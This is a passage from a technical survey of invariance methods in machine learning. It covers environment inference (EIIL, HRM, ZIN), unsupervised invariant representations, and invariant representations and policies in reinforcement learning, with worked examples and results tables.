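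They also argue that inferred environments can be better than recorded ones. Their example has two collections of cat and dog photographs. In both, 90% of the cats are by the water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Irma, a photographer who signs her pictures, took 90% of the cat pictures in one collection and 10% in the other. Comparing the collections shows that her signature is a spurious feature, but the background looks stable. Dividing each collection further, so that cats by the water and cats on grass are in separate environments, would show that the background is spurious too.

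In one simulation, 95% of the training data came from a source with a strong spurious correlation and 5% from a source where the correlation was weakly reversed. The table gives errors over ten test environments.

| Method | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| HRM, one round | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| IRM with the true sources | 0.456 | 0.472 |
| HRM | 0.449 | 0.465 |

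Most of HRM's improvement over ERM comes from repeating the two steps. Liu and colleagues also tested it on car insurance, income and house-price data, where it had the best results in 16 of 18 test environments. IRM did worse on these data even with environment labels. But for house prices, the labels only separated houses built in 1900–1910 from those built in 1910–1920, and nobody knows whether that division exposes the unstable relations.

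Tests of HRM by other researchers have had mixed results. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, where the reliability of a spurious feature changed over time, HRM never did better than guessing. On a different split of house-price data, its worst error was 0.57, which was lower than for ERM (0.67) and IRM with manually defined periods (0.68), but higher than for ZIN with the year of construction (0.48). Like EIIL, HRM uses the outcome to assign examples to environments, so its clusters can reflect noise in the outcome instead of differences between sources.

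HRM also requires the stable and unstable features to be separate columns of the data, so it can't be used on raw images. A follow-up, *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021), instead clusters on a learned representation of the unstable part.

### Inferred and recorded environments

The three methods make different assumptions in place of environment labels.

| Method | Assumption | When it fails |
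|---|---|---|
| EIIL | The reference model relies on the spurious feature | ERM has learned the invariant feature |
| HRM | Hidden sources differ mainly in the spurious relations, clearly enough to cluster | Clusters reflect noise or changes in a useful relation |
| ZIN | A recorded variable tracks changes in the spurious relations and adds nothing to the invariant features | The variable affects the outcome directly, or is unrelated to the changes |

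ZIN's assumption is the easiest to judge in advance, since people often know whether the time or place of a measurement could affect the outcome directly. Whether EIIL's assumption holds depends on what a network happens to learn, and checking it requires knowing which feature is spurious.

Methods that infer environments still have hyperparameters, which researchers often choose using information about environments or groups. The next table compares inferred and recorded environments and shows which data were used to choose the hyperparameters. The recorded environments are the true groups for Waterbirds, comments with and without identity mentions for CivilComments, and a division by gender for CelebA.

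| Dataset and measure | ERM | Inferred | Recorded | Basis for the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% (EIIL) | 65.5% | Original IRM settings |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% (EIIL) | 84.6% | Earlier study's validation data, with more balanced groups than in training |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% (EIIL) | 69.8% | Worst-group accuracy on validation data |
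| CelebA, worst environment | 47.6% | 67.3% (ZIN) | 75.0% | Not stated |

Recorded environments give better results on all three real datasets, by about 3 to 8 points. Reusing the original settings on Colored MNIST avoids new tuning on the test environment, but doesn't remove the effect of any tuning that produced those settings. On the census data, Creager and colleagues chose the best of 20 settings for each method by test accuracy, and they say this makes the results too optimistic. Someone without group labels could not have tuned the methods this way on CivilComments either. For income prediction, Liu and colleagues instead used 100 validation examples from the same two groups as the training data, which is closer to what a user could do.

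### Invariance without outcomes

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, consider the opposite situation, in which the environments are known but there are no outcome labels. Without an outcome, one cannot ask whether the relation between the features and $Y$ is stable. They therefore call a representation $\phi$ invariant if the features themselves have the same distribution in every environment:

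$$P^{e}(\phi(X)) = P^{e'}(\phi(X)) \quad \text{for all } e, e'$$

Subject to this constraint, the model should describe the data as well as possible, which prevents it from choosing a constant.

Many domain adaptation methods use the same criterion, which rejected the true cause $X_1$ in the first section. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in each training environment, so color meets the criterion even though its relation to the label changes. A representation that meets the criterion can therefore be useless or misleading for a later prediction task.

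Their linear method, principal invariant component analysis (PICA), adapts principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. After centering each environment's data at zero, it looks for the direction $u$ of length 1 with the most variance, among directions with equal variance in both environments:

$$\max_u \; u^\top(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)u \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^\top \Sigma_1 u = u^\top \Sigma_2 u$$

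PICA searches only the directions that $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2$ maps to zero, where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices of the two environments. ISR-Cov does much the same in the Gaussian model.

In a synthetic test, an invariant variable with variance 1 enters three measurements with weights $(1, 1, 1)$. An environmental variable enters with weights $(1, 1, -1)$ and has variance 10 in one environment and 2 in the other. The difference between the covariance matrices is zero only in directions perpendicular to $(1, 1, -1)$. Of these, $(1, 1, 2)/\sqrt{6}$ captures the most variance from the invariant variable, and the data projected onto it have the same distribution in both environments. Ordinary principal component analysis would return a direction close to $(1, 1, -1)$, because the environmental variable has more variance.

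A direction can have the same variance in both environments even if $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2$ does not map it to zero, though Norman and Meir claim otherwise. For example, if two uncorrelated measurements have variances 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other, the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has variance 1.5 in both. The difference matrix does not map it to zero, so PICA misses it.

For images they use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the input from them. Their version, VIAE, has two sets of hidden variables. One encoder, shared by all environments, computes the invariant set, and each training environment has its own encoder for the environmental set. A shared decoder combines the two sets into an image. Replacing the environmental variables while keeping the invariant ones fixed should produce an image of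 the same content in another environment.

Norman and Meir tested this on two versions of MNIST. In the first, every image has a white square, which is in the top-left corner in one training environment and the bottom-right corner in the other. In the second, all digits are red in one environment and green in the other. The generated images kept the same digit while the square or color matched the chosen environment. These tests are easier than Colored MNIST in one respect, because the square and the color depend only on the environment, not on the digit. The method also has no encoder for environments absent from training, and in slides on the work, Norman and Meir (2026) leave transfer to unknown environments for future research.

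## Reinforcement learning agents

The predictors discussed so far do not influence the data they receive. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot repeatedly observes a *state*, chooses an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards after multiplying the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

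Reinforcement learning changes the invariance problem in two ways. The agent's policy affects the data, so two environments can look different only because the agent behaved differently in them. A feature can also matter without predicting the current reward. In CartPole, a standard task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but later rewards also depend on how fast both are changing.

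### One hidden state, many appearances

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, apply invariance to environments that look different but work the same way. In a block Markov decision process (block MDP), the agent sees an observation $x$ instead of the hidden state $s$. The hidden state changes with the action $a$ according to $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and produces observations according to $q_e(x \mid s)$. Only $q_e$ differs between environments. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the observations form separate blocks, one per state. For a dishwashing robot, new wallpaper changes the observations but not the location of the dirty plates.

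Zhang, Lyle and colleagues also allow irrelevant parts of the observation to have their own dynamics, which can differ between environments and depend on the hidden state. The background can therefore correlate with the robot's movements, as long as it doesn't affect the reward.

They prove that the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning its direct and indirect causes, are a sufficient state representation in every environment. The reward depends only on its direct causes. The ancestors' next values depend only on their current values and the action, because any cause of an ancestor is also an ancestor. If the environments change only other variables, both relations stay the same, so a policy that is optimal given the ancestors in one environment is optimal in all of them.

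### Finding the ancestors

When the observation consists of separate, meaningful variables, the method uses ICP, the subset test from the yeast study:

1. Take the reward as the target and use ICP to find its direct causes.
2. Add these variables to the representation.
3. Take each new variable as a target and find which variables at one step cause its value at the next.
4. Stop when no new variables appear.

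With $n$ variables, each test uses significance level $\alpha/n$ to limit the total chance of error. The method assumes linear relations, and its computation grows exponentially with $n$, as in ICP.

For example, suppose a robot arm's reward is the height $h$ of its hand plus noise. The joint angle $\theta$ determines the height one step later, and the background color $c$ also follows the angle:

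$$r_t := h_t + \text{noise}, \qquad h_{t+1} := \theta_t + \text{noise}, \qquad c_{t+1} := k\theta_t + \text{noise}$$

Random motor commands set a new angle at every step, and the angle and all the noise terms have variance 1. Room A has $k = 1$ and room B has $k = 2$. Room C also has $k = 1$, but a shaky floor raises the variance of the height noise to 4. The table shows the regressions for the reward.

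| Variables | Room A: coefficients, residual variance | Room B | Room C | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 3 | –, 3 | –, 6 | rejects |
| Color | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 | 0.5, 5.5 | rejects |
| Height | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | accepts |
| Height and color | 1 and 0, 1 | 1 and 0, 1 | 1 and 0, 1 | accepts |

Adding the current angle to any row changes nothing, because the current angle affects only later rewards. Height is the only variable in every accepted subset, so ICP returns it. The search then continues with height as the target. If the angles vary more in a fourth room, ICP finds that the angle causes the next height. The angle has no causes among the three variables, so the search ends with height and angle and leaves out color.

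Room C has to be left out when height is the target, because it changes the noise in the height, which would make ICP miss the angle.

ICP could not have found the ancestors from rooms A and B alone. These rooms differ only in color, so the empty subset passes and ICP returns no variables. ICP needs rooms in which the ancestors behave differently, but the theorem about carrying policies over assumes that they behave the same in every room. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues acknowledge part of this conflict in an appendix. They say that ICP still finds the right variables when environments change the ancestors, but that the resulting representation no longer has exactly the same dynamics everywhere. This does little harm in the example, because extra noise doesn't change the average effect of an angle on later rewards.

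Ordinary regression on all three variables would also ignore the color here, given enough data. A predictor is more likely to rely on color when the agent's readings of the height are noisy, or when a network learns the color more easily than the height.

### Learning the state from images

For images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues replace the subset search with neural networks. A shared encoder $\phi$ extracts the state features, and a separate encoder for each environment extracts everything else. Dynamics models predict the next value of both sets of features, and a decoder turns the predictions into the next image. The objective is

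$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi))$$

where $J_D$ is the error in predicting the next image and $J_R$ the error in predicting the reward. $C$ is a classifier that tries to identify the environment from the state features, and $H$ is the entropy of its output, which is high when it cannot tell.

The last term pushes the features toward the same distribution in every environment. In the first section, this criterion ruled out the true cause. The criterion is safer in a block MDP, where the hidden states behave the same way in every environment. But if the agent does better in one room than another, it visits different states there, and the classifier may identify the room from features that the agent needs.

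Zhang, Lyle and colleagues bound the resulting error in the expected return $Q^\pi(x, a)$ of taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$:

$$\left|Q^\pi(x, a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(\phi(x), a)\right| \leq \frac{J_R^\infty + \gamma L J_D^\infty}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here $\bar{Q}^\pi$ is the return according to the learned model, $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are the model's largest errors in predicting the reward and the next features, and $L$ limits how quickly the return can change with the features. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and both errors at 0.01, the bound is about 2, compared with a return of 100 for a constant reward of 1. But $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are maxima over all observations, including images from new rooms, so training data alone isn't enough to establish that they are small.

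The experiments test progressively harder versions of the problem:

- In a linear system with three variables and three training environments, the subset method kept the two relevant variables. A predictor based on them had no additional error when the third variable took new values, while the error of a regression on all three could grow without limit.
- In a simulated running robot seen against two background colors, the image method predicted movements against new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled images.
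- In imitation learning, where the agent copies an expert's actions, two camera angles served for training and another for testing. Errors at the new angle rose during training for every method, but more slowly for the invariant one.
- In a cart-and-pole task, an extra input was a multiple of one of the true state variables. The multiple was 1 and 2 in training and 3 in the test, and noise with variance 0.01 made the true variable less attractive. The gap between training and test performance was much smaller than for ordinary training on the pooled data.

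They plotted averages over ten runs for the last three. IRM did worse than their method on the running robot and the cart, and they found it "very brittle to tune in practice". They did not test a reversed correlation like the one in Colored MNIST. In the cart test, an agent that relied on the extra input and assumed it was 1.5 times the variable would estimate the variable at twice its true value, but with the right sign.

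Later work applies the same idea to other parts of the problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2021 method by Bica and colleagues that uses invariant causal representations for imitation learning. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that keep features that predict returns with low, consistent error across environments. If "consistent" means the errors must be equally large, these methods could have the same trouble as V-REx when rewards are noisier in one environment.

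### Bisimulation

Another approach uses bisimilarity to define the right representation without comparing environments. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. In the robot example, two states with the same height and angle but different colors are bisimilar.

Exact equality is too strict for continuous states, so a bisimulation metric measures how far apart two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ are:

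$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \left[(1-c)\left|R(s_i, a) - R(s_j, a)\right| + c\, W\left(P(\cdot \mid s_i, a), P(\cdot \mid s_j, a)\right)\right]$$

$R$ is the reward, $P$ is the distribution of the next state and $c$ is a number below 1. $W$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. With $c = 0.9$, two states whose rewards differ by 1 now and are equal afterwards are 0.1 apart. If the difference comes one step later, they are 0.09 apart. The metric therefore depends on the joint angle even though the angle doesn't affect the current reward.

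Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an image encoder so that the distance between two codes matches a version of this metric for the current policy. They link the ideal representation to the reward's causal ancestors, which would make it the same one the block MDP method is designed to find. Their method needs no environment labels, but it still needs varied data. In a single room where color always matches the angle, an encoder could satisfy the criterion by using the color to infer the angle.

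"Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction" tested deep bisimulation for control (DBC) on simulated robots. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns to reconstruct the images generally did best. When natural videos played in the background, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. In a driving simulator with realistic images, DBC covered an average of 179 m per episode, compared with 123 m for an agent trained directly on the images and 107 m for DeepMDP, another method that learns a representation. However, DBC's collisions were more violent than DeepMDP's, with an average intensity of 2,673 compared with 1,958.

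Bisimulation uses the reward to determine what is irrelevant. An encoder trained for walking also worked when the researchers rewarded the robot for standing or running, which depend on much the same variables. They expect it to fail at picking up objects, since objects don't affect the reward for walking. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases the metric on what the agent can control instead of on the reward.

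*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) casts doubt on whether learned bisimulation representations reliably discard noise. In a two-dimensional maze with five additional noise inputs, the representations captured task-irrelevant noise that was correlated over time. The paper attributes this to the predictive model used in training, which does not guarantee the ideal bisimulation relation. Persistent noise is predictable, so a representation can keep it and still predict its own future well. Many real distractions, such as moving clouds or traffic, also persist.

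### One action rule for every environment

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply the IRM constraint directly to actions, without modeling the dynamics. They look for a representation on which a single action rule earns the highest possible return in every training environment. Their optimization problem is the same as IRM's, except that it maximizes returns instead of minimizing risks.

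To solve it, invariant policy optimization (IPO) adapts the game between environments described in the Colored MNIST section, replacing the classifiers with policies. The theory carries over, but there is still no guarantee that the turns lead to an equilibrium.

The first task is a linear control problem with 20 state variables. The agent sees 20 readings that fully determine the state and 1,000 distractor readings that mix the state variables differently in each environment. The distractors are therefore informative in training but misleading in a new environment. The table gives the average cost in new environments, where lower is better.

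| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary training, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO on raw readings | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| IPO with a learned representation | 71.3 | 53.9 | 45.3 |
| Policy that sees the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

With ten environments, IPO on raw readings removes about 70% of the gap between ordinary training and the ideal, while just adding a second layer to the policy removes almost half. With only 100 distractors and five environments, the two-layer policy has a lower cost (36.3) than either version of IPO (42.5 and 38.5).

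The gains on the other two tasks are smaller. In one, a grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. After training with red and green keys, IPO earned an average reward of 0.85 with grey keys, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.03 and 0.12, so the improvement is clearer in consistency than in average reward. The simulator encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the test also requires the network to handle an unusually large input.

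In the last task, a simulated robot learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1. At friction levels between 1.1 and 1.5, IPO's success rate was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training. IPO succeeded 99.0% of the time at the lowest level and 81.0% at the highest, compared with 96.6% and 78.2% for ordinary training. In all five runs, IPO learned to pull the handle with the inside of the robot's hook. Ordinary training relied in three runs on the outside of the hook, which works less well on stiff doors.

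Friction also changes the physics, not just the appearance, so the best action may differ between doors, and there may be no single rule that is exactly optimal for all of them. Sonar and colleagues used a lower learning rate for IPO than for ordinary training in all three tasks, which makes it harder to attribute the smaller gains to invariance.

### Decisions from existing records

In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study a simpler decision problem, the contextual bandit. In each round, the agent sees some features, takes one action and receives one reward. The action has no effect on later rounds. A doctor choosing a dose for each new patient faces roughly this problem. The agent must learn from records of decisions made under an earlier policy.

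In a version of their example, $U$ is a hidden variable, and the features are $X_2$ and $X_1 := \gamma_e U$ plus noise. The coefficient $\gamma_e$ differs between environments and is not the discount factor. One action earns $X_2 + U$ and the other earns $-(X_2 + U)$, plus noise. If $U$, $X_2$ and the noise all have mean 0 and variance 1, the average rewards are as follows.

| Policy, learned where $\gamma_e = 1$ | $\gamma_e = 1$ | $\gamma_e = 0$ | $\gamma_e = -1$ |
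|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X2 only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uses X1 and X2 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The policy that uses only $X_2$ earns the same reward in every environment, and the policy that uses both features earns more as long as $\gamma_e$ stays above 0.25.

Finding the invariant features is difficult because the old policy affects the records. Suppose it chose the first action when $X_1$ was positive and the second when $X_1$ was negative, each with probability 0.9. The average reward at $X_2 = 0$ is then 0.45 where $\gamma_e = 1$ and −0.45 where $\gamma_e = -1$. A direct test would reject $X_2$, although it is the right feature to use.

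Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the records to imitate a policy that uses only the features under test. To imitate a policy that always takes the first action, for instance, they would drop the cases with the second action and weight each remaining case by one divided by the probability that the old policy took the first action. If that probability was 0.1, the case gets a weight of 10. They then run a test like ICP's faster one on the resampled data, but compare only the average residuals between environments. In the example, $X_2$ now passes this test.

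The imitated policy affects what the test can detect. If the policy always takes the first action, the average residual for $X_1$ and $X_2$ together is zero whether $\gamma_e$ is 1 or −1, so the test does not detect the change. If the policy follows the sign of $X_1$, the averages are 0.56 and −0.56. One version of the method therefore uses half of the data to find a policy that exposes differences and the other half to run the test. After testing every subset of features, the method learns the best policy for each accepted subset and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward.

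Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best invariant policy has the highest worst-case reward of all policies under three main conditions:

- At least one subset of the features is invariant in all environments, and the method can identify the invariant subsets from the training environments.
- Every hidden variable directly affects the reward.
- For every environment there is another with the same distribution of observed features, but in which the unstable features reveal nothing about the hidden variables.

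The last condition means that the link between $X_1$ and $U$ might disappear, as it does at $\gamma_e = 0$. Even without the last two conditions, the best invariant policy earns at least as much reward in every environment as always taking the same action. If there are no hidden variables and every environment covers the full range of the features, ordinary training on the pooled data already gives the best worst-case policy. This matches the robot example, where pooled regression did not use the color once it had accurate height readings.

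The researchers tested the method on records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between people. The records came from 21 research groups on four continents. They sorted the groups into four environments by the racial makeup of their patients, as a stand-in for continent, and held out each environment in turn. The actions were a low, medium or high dose.

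On the original data, the invariant policy did about as well as policies trained on the pooled records. The researchers then removed two genetic variables and added a feature that depended on them differently in each environment. With this change, the invariant policy earned more reward than the pooled policies in most held-out environments. For one of the four held-out environments, the test failed to exclude the artificial feature, possibly because the feature's relation to the dose differed too little between the other three.

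Even this test is partly simulated, because the researchers generated the recorded doses with an artificial policy and calculated the rewards from each patient's known best dose. The robots, doors and cars in the other experiments were entirely simulated, and Sonar and colleagues leave the transfer to physical robots for future work.
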